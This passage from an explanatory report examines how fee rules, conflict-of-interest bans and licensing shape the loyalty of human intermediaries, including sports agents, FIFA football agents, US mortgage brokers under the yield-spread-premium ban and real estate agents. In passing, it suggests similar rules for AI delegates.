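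Clients also rarely challenge the advice afterwards. *Settlement Malpractice* examined ten years of data from eleven jurisdictions and found that settlement conduct or advice featured in fewer than 1% of reported legal malpractice cases and about 1.5% of bar complaints. Clients who did complain rarely won. These rates may be low partly because most advice is good, but also because clients who never learn what a trial would have brought have little basis for a complaint.

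Polinsky and Rubinfeld note that a client who sets the settlement demand will ask for too much if the lawyer prepares fully. This is because the lawyer pays for the trial. If the offer in the example rose to $140,000, accepting it would leave the lawyer and client together $20,000 better off than going to trial. But the client would get about $93,300 by settling and could expect $100,000 from a trial, so the client would refuse. A client who had to pay two-thirds of the trial costs would expect only $80,000 from a trial and would settle.

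## How do player unions and leagues regulate sports agents?

In the United States, the players' unions in basketball, football and baseball decide who may act as an agent and which conflicts of interest to forbid. The basketball and football unions also limit agents' fees. An injured person may hire a lawyer only once and has little chance of learning whether the settlement was a good one. Professional athletes may also negotiate only a few contracts in a career, but their union deals with every agent in the league. A body run by users might one day regulate AI delegates in a similar way.

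### Why a union can license agents

American labour law makes a union the exclusive representative of its group of workers, so an employer may not bargain over pay with one of them unless the union agrees. Sports unions use this power to negotiate minimum pay and standard terms, and let each player negotiate for more. A union could handle those negotiations itself, but the NBA has about 450 players, and the law firm Constangy's *Agent’s lawsuit against Malik Beasley indicates failure by basketball players union* calls that workload impractical. The basketball players' union therefore delegates the work to agents who accept its rules (NBPA, 2025). A player may still negotiate for himself or ask the union to do it.

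To be certified by the players' union, a basketball agent needs a four-year degree or enough negotiating experience to substitute for it, and must pass a background check and an exam on the league's collective agreement. Clubs may negotiate only with certified agents. Baseball's collective agreement, for example, bars clubs from negotiating a player's salary with any agent except the certified one he has chosen. An agent who loses certification can no longer negotiate with any club, a far heavier penalty than a home seller or a plaintiff can impose.

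The U.S. Supreme Court's *H. A. Artists & Associates v. Actors' Equity Assn* (1981) gives unions a defense when excluded agents complain that the system restricts competition. Actors' Equity, the stage actors' union, licensed theatrical agents and disciplined members who used unlicensed ones. The Court held that the unions' exemption from antitrust law covered this, because agents' fees affect the wages a union exists to protect. An agent who takes 10% of a minimum wage leaves the actor with less than the minimum. According to Lexplug's case summary, *H.A. Artists & Associates, Inc. v. Actors' Equity Association*, the exemption did not cover the fees that Equity charged the agents.

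Thomas Collins, who had been the agent of the basketball star Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, challenged the NBPA on similar grounds. Quimbee's *Collins v. NBPA & Grantham* recounts that he let his certification lapse when Abdul-Jabbar sued him for breaches of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act for another person's benefit. After he settled the suit and reapplied, the union investigated and turned him down. The trial judge ruled for the union in *Collins v. National Basketball Players Ass'n* (Matsch, 1991), and an appeals court agreed in 1992. Thirty years later, another appeals court quoted the case when it rejected a claim that the union and the league had conspired to keep a man out of the agents' exam (Sports Litigation Alert's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Sports Agent’s Antitrust Claim*).

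Under this arrangement the agent has two principals. Harvard's Football Players Health Study (2016) describes football agents as agents of both the player and the union. The player and the union usually, but not always, want the same thing. A basketball agent may not negotiate away any benefit in the collective agreement, even for a player who would rather have the money. This rule protects other players from pressure to give up the same benefit, but leaves the player who wanted the trade somewhat worse off.

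### What the fee limits do

The football union limits an agent's fee to 3% of the player's pay, so an extra $1 million for the player brings the agent at most $30,000. The limit in basketball is generally 4%, and the baseball union sets no percentage. Under the stopping rule, an agent facing another $5,000 of work gains from it only if it should raise the contract by more than the amount in the last column:

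| Sport | Fee | Agent's share of an extra $1 million | Gain needed to justify $5,000 of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 3% (the limit) | $30,000 | $166,667 |
| Basketball | 4% (the limit on pay above the minimum) | $40,000 | $125,000 |
| Baseball | 5% (an example) | $50,000 | $100,000 |

These shares are closer to a listing agent's 1.5% than to an injury lawyer's third, but the contracts are large. On a $50 million football contract, $166,667 is a third of 1%, and an agent can often hope to gain that much by holding out. On a $1 million contract, it is 17%. As with limits on lawyers' fees, a low cap may do the most harm to the clients who bring in the smallest fees.

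Basketball agents have an odd incentive when a player earns close to the minimum. They may charge up to 2% of a minimum salary, but up to 4% of the whole salary if it is any higher. Suppose the minimum is $2 million. A player who signs for that amount pays up to $40,000 and keeps $1.96 million. If the agent wins him another $30,000, the fee can rise to $81,200, leaving him with $1,948,800. The agent then gains $41,200 from the raise, while the player ends up $11,200 worse off. The fee rules allow agents to charge less than the limit but don't require it.

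Baseball's rules, which accompany Guerra's *2023 Amendments to the MLBPA Agent Regulations* (2023), prevent this loss. Unless the player was a free agent, he must keep more than the minimum salary after paying the fee. With a minimum of $800,000 and a 5% fee, a player who signs for $830,000 would normally owe $41,500, but under this rule he owes less than $30,000. Until his salary reaches about $842,000, however, nearly every dollar above the minimum can go to the agent.

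For first-round draft picks in basketball, the collective agreement sets a pay scale and guarantees 80% of it. The agent may charge either 4% of the pay above that guarantee or 2% of the minimum salary. If the scale is $5 million and the player signs for $6 million, the fee is 4% of $2 million, or $80,000, instead of 4% of the full $6 million, or $240,000. This resembles a contract in which a home seller pays an agent only for money above a set price, but a basketball agent cannot talk the threshold down because the league and the union have already agreed on it.

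The basketball and baseball unions also forbid agents to collect fees on money the player never receives, though a player may choose to pay the fee early. Agents therefore have less reason to seek a large contract total that depends on bonuses the player is unlikely to earn.

### Agents with other loyalties

Basketball and baseball agents may represent several players at one club, even when those players compete for the same money. Suppose a team has $20 million left for two clients of an agent who charges 3%. The agent earns $600,000 however the team divides the money, so they have no financial reason to seek a larger share for either player, and may favour the one more likely to remain a client. A complete ban would limit players' choice, because they could not hire a teammate's agent. The baseball union instead reserves the right to make an agent drop one of two similar players.

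Unions are stricter about agents who also represent people on the management side. An agent who also works for a coach or general manager has a reason not to antagonise someone who helps decide a player's pay. In 2016 the NBPA told agents it would begin to "strictly enforce" its ban on representing both sides and gave them six months to hand over clients, according to Sports Illustrated's *NBPA informs agents of tighter restrictions, tougher penalties* (2016). *Epstein Declaration* (Epstein, 2020), a court filing, quotes the football union's bans on agents holding a stake in a club or taking money from one where this would create a conflict of interest.

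One person at an agency may still represent a player while a colleague represents his coach. Under the NBPA's current rules, the player must be notified and the coach's representative must take no part in recruiting him. But the agency earns money from both sides, as a real estate brokerage does when it represents both the buyer and the seller of a house.

The baseball union has gone furthest in regulating the firms behind the agents. Its 2019 rules mention cases in which investors or affiliated companies controlled an agent's decisions. Since 2023, an agency and all its subsidiaries have needed the union's written approval to do business with the league or a club. If the agency will not reveal the terms of such a deal, the union presumes a conflict of interest, even if the agency has promised the club confidentiality.

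The football union certifies only individuals, not companies. In November 2025 a North Carolina appeals court held that the union therefore had no jurisdiction over a dispute between two agents' companies about players they had represented together. *The NFLPA Should Amend Its Jurisdiction In Its Agent Regulations* (Deubert, 2025) argues that the decision does not reflect how agents operate. The basketball union also certifies only individuals, but it can punish an agent who fails to report violations by the agent's employer.

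### Early contracts and recruiting money

Players can dismiss their agents easily. A basketball player may do so at any time, and an agreement with a baseball agent lasts at most a year. The threat of dismissal gives agents a reason to work hard, but it can also lead them to push for a contract too soon. In baseball, an agent who negotiates a long contract can still collect fees on its later seasons after the player has left for a rival agent.

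Suppose a club offers a young baseball player $40 million over six years, and waiting would bring him $60 million on average. An agent who charges 5% would earn $2 million from the early deal, or an average of $3 million from waiting if the player stays. If there is a 40% chance that the player will have changed agents by then, waiting is worth only $1.8 million to the agent, who does better by recommending the early deal. Accepting it might still be sensible for the player, since an injury could leave him with far less than $40 million. The agent can therefore stress that risk honestly, and the player cannot easily tell how much the agent's own financial interest influences the advice.

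The baseball union intervenes in these decisions by identifying players who are likely to receive early long-term offers and notifying their agents. Within three weeks, the agent must send the player and the union a written analysis that projects the player's future salaries and sets out the advantages and disadvantages of signing now. The agent must consult the union on the draft and then go through it with the player. This gives the player the information he needs to question his agent's advice, with help from people who earn no commission on his contract. The union is not entirely neutral, because one player's high salary helps the next player argue for more.

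Agents also spend money to win clients. A basketball agent may offer a player a lower fee but not cash. An agent who pays someone to recruit a player must disclose the payment in writing before the player signs, and may not pay the player's relatives or anyone else who already knew him to do so. Baseball agents must report any substantive conversation with a player who is not their client, in advance if possible.

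These rules did not stop the agent Daniel Hazan from giving the basketball player Malik Beasley $650,000, ostensibly as an advance on marketing income. Hazan later sued Beasley for allegedly failing to repay it, and won a default judgment of $1 million in March 2026. Deubert (2026), in *The NBPA Amends Its Agent Regulations*, put most of the blame on the union for failing to protect its members. The NBPA explicitly banned marketing advances in September 2025, during the lawsuit. A player who owes his agent that much money may find it hard to dismiss him, even if the rules make it easy.

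### Players without agents

Some players negotiate their own contracts. The quarterback Lamar Jackson negotiated a five-year, $260 million contract with the Baltimore Ravens in 2023 without an agent. A 3% fee would have cost him $7.8 million, so an agent who charged that much would have had to win more than $268 million to leave him better off. Jackson's contract is weak evidence about what agents add, because nobody knows what an agent would have won. He had also already been named the league's most valuable player, so the club hardly needed persuading of his worth. Comparing many players with and without agents would not fully solve the problem, because the players who go without one may be those who need one least. The Collins and Beasley cases are equally weak evidence of how often agents fail their clients.

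### College athletes

College athletes used to have little to negotiate, because the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most college sport, did not let colleges pay them salaries. Laws passed then were meant mainly to stop agents from secretly signing students, which could cost the students their eligibility to play. The federal Sports Agent Responsibility and Trust Act of 2004 forbids agents to recruit students with gifts or false promises. Agents must warn students in writing that signing may end their eligibility, and both must notify the college within 72 hours of signing, or before the next game if that is sooner. Most states have adopted a uniform law that also requires agents to register and lets students cancel the agreement within 14 days. Neither the federal act nor the uniform law limits agents' fees or requires agents to pass an exam.

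In August 2018 the NCAA let men's basketball players hire agents for the NBA draft, but only agents it had certified. Edelman and Karcher (2020), in *The NCAA’s Agent Certification Program*, describe how NBA agents refused to submit to the programme. The NCAA had a weaker claim than a union to regulate players' agents, because a union gains when players sign better contracts, while colleges lose good players who leave for the NBA.

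Since July 2025, the settlement of *House v. NCAA* has allowed colleges to pay athletes directly, up to about $20.5 million per college in the first year. An agent who bargains with a college over this money has much the same incentives as a professional athlete's agent, but no players' union certifies the agent, limits the fee or examines the contract.

### FIFA's rules for football agents

FIFA, which governs association football worldwide, tried to impose many of the same rules on agents in every country. It is an organisation of national football associations, not a players' union, so it has no comparable exemption from competition law. According to Football Legal's *RRC Sports* (2026), FIFA adopted its agent regulations in December 2022, and the last of them took effect on 1 October 2023.

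FIFA's rules limit a player's agent to 5% of annual pay up to $200,000 and 3% of anything above that, while an agent for the selling club may take 10% of the transfer fee. Suppose a club sells a player for $20 million, and his new contract pays $2 million a year for four years. The selling club's agent could earn $2 million and the player's agent about $256,000. Someone doing both jobs would care much more about the transfer fee than about the player's wages, although the buying club pays both. FIFA therefore banned agents from acting for more than one party to a transfer, except for the player and the buying club together if both consent. It also generally required clients to pay their own agents.

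Agents challenged FIFA's rules in several countries. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the rules, but a German court issued an injunction against many of them and a Madrid court ordered the Spanish federation not to adopt the fee cap. According to the law firm Peterka Partners, an English football tribunal found on 30 November 2023 that the cap would breach British competition law. FIFA then suspended the disputed rules worldwide. Crowe's *Football players agent fees update* explained that clubs could keep paying players' agents, and that an agent could still act for several parties with the parties' written consent. In December 2025 FIFA reported that clubs' spending on agents had reached a new high.

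The European Union's highest court ruled on agents twice in July 2026. Skadden's *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance* (2026) analyses both cases. In the first, about the German football association, the court held that rules meant to protect the integrity of competitions are not automatically illegal because they also affect agents. A week later, in case C-209/23, it said that FIFA may hold a dominant position in the market for agents' services in international transfers, because it writes the rules, supervises agents and punishes them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice rules on whether FIFA’s rules relating to agents*, 2026). The judges left it to the regional court in Mainz, where two agents had sued, to decide whether aims such as avoiding conflicts of interest and protecting young players justify FIFA's fee cap and its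 ban on agents representing several parties.

The judges were firmer on two other points. FIFA had allowed agents to approach a rival's client only in the last two months of an exclusive agreement, while the current agent could renegotiate at any time. They found that this appeared to break the ban on cartels. They also held that data protection law prevents FIFA from publishing every sanction on agents and details of all their deals, which makes it harder for players to compare agents by their past conduct and fees.

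FIFA (2026) welcomed the judgment as support for its licence, its fee cap and its ban on multiple representation. The judges had held that such rules can be justified, but not that FIFA's are. FIFA said it would invite agents to talks to seek an agreed solution, with a new transfer system due to start on 1 January 2027.

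## What happened when lenders could no longer pay mortgage brokers for higher rates?

FIFA had to suspend its limits on agents paid by more than one side of a deal, but mortgage brokers in the United States have worked under a similar ban since 2011. A mortgage broker finds a borrower a home loan from among several lenders, and the lender that makes the loan often pays the broker. Before the ban, lenders commonly paid more for loans with higher interest rates. Brokers therefore gained when the borrower got a worse deal, whereas a listing agent or an injury lawyer gains at least a little when the client gets a better one.

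### The yield spread premium

Suppose a borrower wants $200,000 over 30 years and qualifies for a 6% rate, which would cost about $1,199 a month. The broker instead arranges a loan at 6.5%. The borrower pays $65 more a month, and the lender pays the broker, say, $4,000. This payment to the broker is called a yield spread premium. The Federal Reserve's *Truth in Lending* (2010), the rule that banned such payments, defined the premium as the present value of the difference between the lowest rate the lender would have accepted and the rate the broker obtained.

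Lenders could afford these payments because they sell most of their loans to investors, who pay more for a loan that brings in more interest. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the rules from the Federal Reserve, reports in *Regulation Z's Mortgage Loan Originator Rules Review* (2023) that the lender passed part of the higher price on to the broker and kept the rest. Loan officers, who do similar work as employees of a lender, often earned commissions in the same way, and the rules cover both groups as "loan originators".

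The premium also had a reasonable use. Many borrowers have little cash to spare, and with a higher rate, the lender's payment can replace the broker's upfront fee. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed finalizes ban on lender-paid bonuses for mortgage brokers* (2010) gave the example of a homeowner who wants to refinance without paying closing costs. The table shows what three arrangements would cost the borrower, compared with a 6% loan and no broker's fee. The figures include the extra monthly payments and the slightly larger debt that remains on a 6.5% loan.

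| Arrangement | Cost if the borrower repays after 4 years | Cost if the borrower repays after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, borrower pays the broker $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 6.5%, lender pays the broker $4,000 | about $4,010 | about $7,020 |
| 6.5%, lender and borrower each pay the broker $4,000 | about $8,010 | about $11,020 |

A borrower who expects to move within four years does at least as well with the higher rate as with the fee. One who stays longer pays more in total but may still prefer not to pay $4,000 upfront. The third arrangement is the troubling one, because the borrower pays the broker twice and may know about only one of the payments.

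The broker also had a far stronger incentive than a home buyer's agent did. A buyer's agent on a typical percentage fee lost about $150 by bargaining $10,000 off the price of a house. The broker in this example would lose $4,000 by arranging the 6% loan, which would save the borrower about $7,000 over seven years.

### What borrowers paid before the ban

In a competitive market, a broker who kept the premium and also charged a full fee would lose customers to one who did not. The CFPB gave two reasons why competition was too weak to prevent this. People take out only a few mortgages in their lives, so they may not know what terms to expect, and many do not shop around. In surveys the CFPB cited, a significant share of home buyers had seriously considered only one lender or broker before applying. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, put the share who don't shop around at about a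 third in 2022.

Comparing offers is also hard for borrowers who try. Bunce, McFarlane and colleagues explain that a borrower has to weigh the interest rate, the yield spread premium, closing costs and discount points, which are upfront payments that lower the rate. In *An Analysis Of Mortgage Closing*, Courchane split the borrower's cost into fees paid at closing and the value of the extra interest over the life of the loan. Courchane noted that a researcher would ideally convert that extra interest into its value today, but this proved impractical even for a specialist and would be harder still for a family choosing a loan.

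Berndt, Hollifield and Sandas (2012) studied brokers' earnings from each loan, including both the borrower's direct fee and the lender's premium. The premium and the recorded features of the loan, property, borrower and broker explained less than 40% of the variation in direct fees. The unexplained part was skewed, with a sizeable fraction of borrowers paying far more than these factors predicted.

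To explain this, Berndt and colleagues used a model by Woodward and Hall in which the broker learns the most a borrower would pay and has all the bargaining power. In that model, a borrower who does not know the going rate pays more for the same work. But some of the unexplained variation could reflect extra work that the data did not record, such as sorting out a complicated application.

They also found that loans that earned the broker more were more likely to fall into arrears, but almost all of that link came from the direct fees rather than the premium. High fees may leave borrowers with less cash or more debt, or people who agree to them may already be in a weaker position in ways that lenders' records don't show. The premium can still harm borrowers, since someone can overpay by $65 a month for years without missing a payment. But a rule aimed at the premium would not necessarily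 reduce arrears, and direct fees needed attention too.

### Why the Federal Reserve gave up on a warning

The Federal Reserve first proposed disclosure. At hearings in 2006 and 2007, consumer groups asked it to ban yield spread premiums, while several lenders and their trade associations preferred that brokers tell borrowers who paid them and whose interests they represented. In January 2008 the Federal Reserve proposed a written agreement that the broker and borrower would sign before the borrower applied. The agreement would have fixed the broker's total pay, warned that the lender's payment might influence the broker's advice, and explained that the borrower ultimately bore the whole cost, even if the lender paid part of it.

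Researchers then tested the agreement in one-on-one interviews with consumers. Many readers still believed that the broker would serve their best interests. Others concluded, without justification, that brokers cost more than lenders. A borrower who acted on that belief might go straight to a bank and pay more. The Federal Reserve also realised that some firms act as the lender on one loan and the broker on the next, and may not yet know their role when the borrower signs the agreement. It withdrew the proposal in July 2008.

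The interviews tested how people understood the warning, not which loans they would have chosen with or without it, so they are good evidence that it confused people but only indirect evidence that it would have led them to worse loans. Written notices can work in other settings. In Han and Hong's housing data, buyers' agents steered fewer clients to in-house listings after a law required such notices. But a home buyer who learns that one firm represents both sides can look at other houses, while a borrower who learns about the premium still needs to know what rate another lender would have offered.

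Borrowers' trust in brokers and loan officers may explain much of the result. In a 2003 survey of older Americans who had refinanced, most said they had relied "a lot" on their broker or loan officer to find the best mortgage. Some participants in the Federal Reserve's tests also thought that brokers and lenders had no discretion over loan terms, in which case shopping around would be pointless.

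### The three sets of rules

The Federal Reserve published its ban on 24 September 2010. An association of mortgage brokers sued, and an appeals court paused the ban on 31 March 2011, the day before it was due to take effect. The court lifted the pause on 5 April, and the ban took effect the next day.

The rule had three main parts. Lenders could no longer base an originator's pay on the terms of a loan, except for the amount borrowed. If the borrower paid the originator directly, nobody else could pay the originator for the same loan. And an originator could not steer a borrower to a loan that paid the originator more than other loans they could have offered, unless that loan was in the borrower's interest.

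Congress had meanwhile passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Section 1403 wrote most of the same restrictions into law and added a stricter one. If a lender paid the originator, the borrower could not pay the lender upfront points or fees, apart from certain charges for outside services. This would have made loan costs easier to compare, because most of the cost would have been in the interest rate. It would also have stopped many borrowers from paying points to lower their rate.

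The act allowed the CFPB to waive that last restriction, and it did. In its 2013 rule, *Loan Originator Compensation Requirements under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)*, the agency explained that it had considered letting lenders charge points and fees only if they also offered a loan without them, but had dropped the idea for fear of confusing borrowers. Most of the rule took effect on 1 January 2014, including a requirement that firms check that their originators held any licence the law required.

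Under the rules as they have stood since then, a lender or broker firm has these options:

| Pay for the person who arranges the loan | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| More for a higher interest rate | No |
| More if the borrower buys title insurance from the broker's affiliate | No |
| A fee from the borrower and a commission from the lender on the same loan | No |
| A smaller commission, to match a rival's offer | Generally no |
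| A percentage of the amount borrowed | Yes |
| The same sum for every loan | Yes |
| An hourly wage | Yes |
| More for complete and accurate paperwork | Yes |
| More for loans that perform well over the long term | Yes |

The ban covers only what the originator receives, so a borrower can still reasonably accept a higher rate, such as 6.5%, in exchange for a lender credit towards closing costs. The broker earns the same whichever loan the borrower picks, so they have less reason to misdescribe the choice.

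Lenders could try to get around a ban on paying brokers for higher rates by paying for something that goes along with them, such as "express" loans that nearly always cost more. The 2013 rule therefore also bans pay based on a proxy for a loan's terms. A factor is a proxy if it consistently varies with a term over a significant number of loans and the originator can add, drop or change it. The rule would ban the bonus for express loans, but it would allow one for loans in a county where rates happen to be higher, because the broker cannot change where the house is. Any similar ban for AI delegates would need a comparable test.

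More expensive loans increase a firm's profits, so bonuses paid from those profits also encourage loan officers to charge borrowers more. The incentive is weaker because the officers share the profits. If 100 officers share them equally, one who adds $4,000 by raising a borrower's rate gets only $40. The CFPB generally banned pay based on profits but made exceptions where the incentive was small. Firms may pay such a bonus if it is no more than 10% of the officer's total pay, or if the officer arranged ten or fewer loans in the previous year. They may also contribute profits to certain retirement plans.

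### The incentives that remain

A broker who earns 2% of the amount borrowed gets $4,000 from the $200,000 loan at either rate, so the broker no longer gains by raising the rate and has no direct incentive to lower it. Under the stopping rule, the broker's marginal share of any saving on interest is zero, as it is for a lawyer on a flat fee. A broker who suspects that one more phone call would find a loan at 5.875% has no reason to make it except reputation and the fear of losing the customer.

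Pay by loan size also gives the broker a mild reason to recommend a larger loan. At 2%, persuading the borrower to take another $20,000 would earn the broker $400. Brokers also have less reason to arrange small loans, because a $60,000 loan takes about as much work as a larger one and pays only $1,200. A lender could avoid both problems by paying the same amount for every loan, but a flat $4,000 would be almost 7% of a $60,000 loan, and somebody would have to pay it.

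Brokers also deal with several lenders, which may pay them at different rates. After the ban, broker firms agreed on a total commission in advance with each lender, mostly between 1.5% and 3% of the loan, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB's LO Compensation Measure Detrimental to Consumers*. On a $200,000 loan, a broker might earn $3,000 from one lender and $6,000 from another, which is why the steering ban matters. Brokers can protect themselves from an accusation of steering by showing the borrower options that include the loan with the lowest rate the borrower is likely to get. Borrowers can then see whether a better rate is available, but those who simply ask the broker which loan to choose are still relying on the broker's loyalty.

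Because the commission is fixed in advance, the broker can't collect a larger one from the same lender when a borrower is trusting. That addresses part of the problem Berndt and colleagues found. But the largest unexplained differences they found were in the fees borrowers paid directly, and brokers may still charge direct fees if the lender pays them nothing.

### The fall in the number of brokers

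Before the ban took effect, lenders considered paying a flat fee for each loan or charging borrowers more upfront to cover commissions, according to American Banker's *Mortgage Pay Limits May Cause Industry Upheaval*. American Banker's *As Deadline on Mortgage Pay Limits Near, Banks Face Tough Calls* reported that some brokers and loan officers were already looking for other jobs because their pay might fall by half. The forecast drop in pay suggests that pay tied to loan terms made up a large part of some originators' income.

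The number of mortgage broker firms fell from 20,625 in 2007 to 6,809 in 2017, but the mortgage market crashed in that period, so the decline can't be attributed to the ban. The CFPB acknowledged that much of the decline may have come before 2010. It could not estimate the number of firms in 2010 because the census it used covers only years ending in 2 and 7.

In the same census, the number of nonbank lenders, which make loans with their own or borrowed money, fell from 10,539 to 3,289 over the same decade. The number of brokers also fell by more than two-thirds, so brokers did not do noticeably worse than firms that had never depended on a lender's premium. The comparison is rough because the ban also changed how those lenders paid their own loan officers. But if the ban had severely hurt brokers in particular, their numbers should have fallen noticeably more than the lenders' did.

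### Rates, fees and evasion

It is harder to tell whether the ban made loans cheaper for borrowers. The riskier part of the market, where lenders had made about $1 trillion of loans in 2006, largely collapsed in 2007, and lenders then tightened their standards severely. Steering into expensive loans would have declined even without the ban. To isolate the ban's effect, a researcher would have to compare lenders that had tied brokers' pay to rates until April 2011 with lenders that had not, before and after that date.

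The CFPB's 2023 review asked the public for comments on how the rules affected small firms. It reported that loan originators now earned mostly a percentage of the amount borrowed, sometimes adjusted for the number of loans, and the bureau judged that this had reduced, "if not eliminate[d]," most of the bad incentives. That is a reasonable inference from how originators' pay changed, but the review did not try to measure what borrowers paid.

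Brokers argued that the rules hurt borrowers. Within months of the Federal Reserve's ban, their trade body asked the CFPB to withdraw it, appealing to politicians' worries about jobs, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Brokers Call on CFPB to Yank Loan Originator Compensation Rule* (2011). When the CFPB issued its own rule, the trade body predicted higher prices and less competition. It also complained that the rule was unfair because a broker's commission was now fixed, while a lender could still increase its profit when it sold the loan to investors. That difference was real, but brokers also had a financial interest in restoring the old system.

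Some firms broke the rules, and between 2013 and 2015 the CFPB took action against four companies whose loan originators had earned more for loans with higher interest rates. One of them, RPM Mortgage, was ordered to pay $19 million. In 2021 and 2022 CFPB examiners reported a subtler violation, in which lenders varied commissions by type of loan when the types also had different terms. These cases show that some lenders kept paying originators for worse terms, but we can't tell how many did, because examiners visit only some firms.

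### Attempts to change the rules

The rule against cutting a commission has drawn the most persistent criticism. Suppose a lender has agreed to pay a broker a 2.5% commission, which comes to $7,500 on a $300,000 loan. If a rival offers the same loan for $1,000 less, the broker might accept $6,500 to keep the customer, but the rule generally forbids it. The CFPB allows a cut only to cover certain unexpected increases in closing costs.

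There is a good reason to stop brokers from cutting their commissions. If cuts were allowed, the lender could set the commission at 3%, or $9,000, and let the broker accept $6,500 when a borrower had a better offer. The broker would then earn $2,500 more on the costlier loans of borrowers who did not shop around, which is close to what the ban on paying brokers for higher rates was meant to stop. Allowing cuts would help borrowers who compare offers, possibly at the expense of the third or so who do not. Nobody can say which effect would be larger without better data on prices.

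In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the CFPB sent a proposal on the rule to the White House for review and marked it for rescission, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CFPB Post-Crisis Mortgage Loan Pay Rule Eyed for Trump Rollback* (2025). The agency cannot abolish the core of the ban, because Congress wrote it into section 1403, but it can remove provisions that the law leaves to its discretion. By July 2026 it had moved the matter to its list of long-term actions, with no deadline. It planned to weigh the costs and benefits of the rule's "limiting effects on price competition" (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency appeared to have decided that several of the discretionary provisions were worth keeping and now preferred to revise the rule.

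The Mortgage Bankers Association wants originators to be allowed to cut their pay to compete. The Community Home Lenders of America would go further and apply the rule only to payments between firms, as Cueto (2026) reported in *CHLA renews LO comp reform calls, urges other changes*. It says this would lead to more small loans and make it easier to match rivals' offers. But unless section 1403 or another rule prevented it, a lender could then pay its own loan officers more for making more expensive loans, and borrowers who went straight to a lender would lose much of the protection that brokers' customers kept.

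In October 2026 the head of the Mortgage Bankers Association told its annual convention that the rule "isn't long for this world". The rule was still unchanged when Sexton (2026) interviewed Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises lenders, for *Industry disappointed CFPB hasn't done more on LO comp, TRID*. Idziak supported letting originators cut their pay. He described a lender who makes the first offer and can't lower it, while a second lender sees that offer and opens with a lower price.

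Idziak also said that some of his clients were competing against lenders that seemed to be ignoring the pay rule, and that nobody was stopping them. This is second-hand, and his clients may be wrong about how their rivals pay people. If he is right, borrowers at those firms may already be dealing with loan officers who earn more for charging a higher rate, while lenders that obey the rule lose staff and customers to those firms.

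## Does licensing make intermediaries more competent or more loyal?

Rules about pay do little if nobody enforces them, and licensing lets a regulator punish agents who break them by taking away their licences. Occupational licensing makes it illegal to do a job without a permit from the state or a body it recognises. In the United States it covers real estate agents, lawyers, mortgage brokers and financial advisers.

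A licence can screen out incompetent people through exams and training, and it can give those who pass something valuable to lose if they misbehave. It can also limit the number of competitors, which raises prices whether or not the service improves. Loyalty depends mainly on the threat of losing the licence. Screening has little direct effect on it, because an agent who knows the market perfectly can still advise a client to accept too little.

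Suppose a disloyal act earns the agent *b* dollars and has probability *q* of losing the agent the licence. Let *V* be the extra income the licence will bring over the rest of the agent's career, compared with the next-best job. The threat of losing the licence deters the agent if *q* × *V* exceeds *b*. A mortgage broker who could collect $4,000 for arranging a more expensive loan, and whose licence is worth $200,000, has a financial reason to refuse only if the chance of losing the licence is above 2%. If the regulator never finds out, *q* is zero and the licence does not make the agent more loyal, however hard the exam was. Limiting competition can strengthen the threat, because a licence is worth more when its holders earn more, but clients then pay higher prices.

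### Stricter requirements for real estate agents

According to an industry report quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2023), new real estate agents need 70 hours of instruction on average, and only 13 in the least demanding state, while cosmetologists need 372. This raises the question of whether more training would help clients.

Massachusetts added continuing education to its licensing requirements for real estate agents in 1999, after their trade association lobbied for it as a way to improve service. Powell and Vorotnikov (2010), in *Real Estate Continuing Education*, found no drop in complaints to the licensing board. But the number of active agents fell by 39–58%, and the income of those who remained rose by 11–17%.

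Those figures suggest most of the agents who left had few clients. If 39% fewer agents had shared the same commissions equally, average income would have risen by 64%. A rise of 11% to 17% implies that the agents who left handled only about a tenth to a seventh of the business, so their departure could hardly have changed the service most clients received.

Entry requirements may do more than refresher courses, since an exam can fail people who don't know the job, while a compulsory course mostly discourages people who have little to gain from staying. *The Effects of Occupational Licensing on Complaints Against Real Estate Agents* reports that entry restrictions lowered complaints but had significant anticompetitive side effects. The timing of such studies also matters. Kenney (2023), in *Market Concentration, Labor Quality, and Efficiency*, examines a 2012 Texas reform that made it harder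 for real estate salespeople to become brokers. She expects applicants to rush in before the deadline for such a change, so the number of brokers should rise before it falls.

### Licences compared with customer reviews

Much better data exist for plumbers, painters and other home-improvement trades. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) analyses more than a million requests for quotes on an American website. Professionals could submit proof of their licence, and the website added a badge to their profile after checking it. The check took a median of six days, and its length varied for reasons unrelated to the professional. The paper therefore compares how often customers hired the same licensed people just before and just after the badge appeared.

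The licensing badge made no significant difference to whether customers hired a professional, but they became noticeably more likely to hire one after the first review. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that customers valued a badge about as much as a $3 discount on a $200 job. In a separate survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing that person.

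Customers might ignore licences because they trust the state to have kept bad workers out already, so Farronato and colleagues also compared states with strict and lenient requirements. One standard deviation of strictness is roughly the difference between pest controllers in Oregon, who must pay $206 and pass two exams, and plumbers in Rhode Island, who must pay $737, pass two exams and have five years' experience. An increase of that size went with 3.2% higher prices and 2.2% fewer quotes per request. The share of jobs that earned a five-star review, which averaged 48%, did not change significantly, and a gain of more than about one percentage point falls outside the margin of error.

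States with strict rules may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers also left out states that did not license a trade, so their results are better evidence about tightening a licence than about abolishing one. The Institute for Justice (2022), which campaigns against licensing, compared Yelp ratings across state borders and found no significant difference in seven of nine cases. In the other two, ratings were higher where the rules were lighter.

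### Where licensing seems to improve quality

Clients often cannot tell good agents from bad ones, so they will pay only a price that suits an average agent, and the best agents may leave for other work. Licensing can prevent this decline in quality by setting a minimum standard, as in a 1979 model by Leland that Farronato and colleagues cite. They also acknowledge that their data could miss rare but very harmful mistakes. For example, a contract law exam for real estate agents might be worthwhile if it prevented one disastrous sale in a thousand, but it would barely change the average rating.

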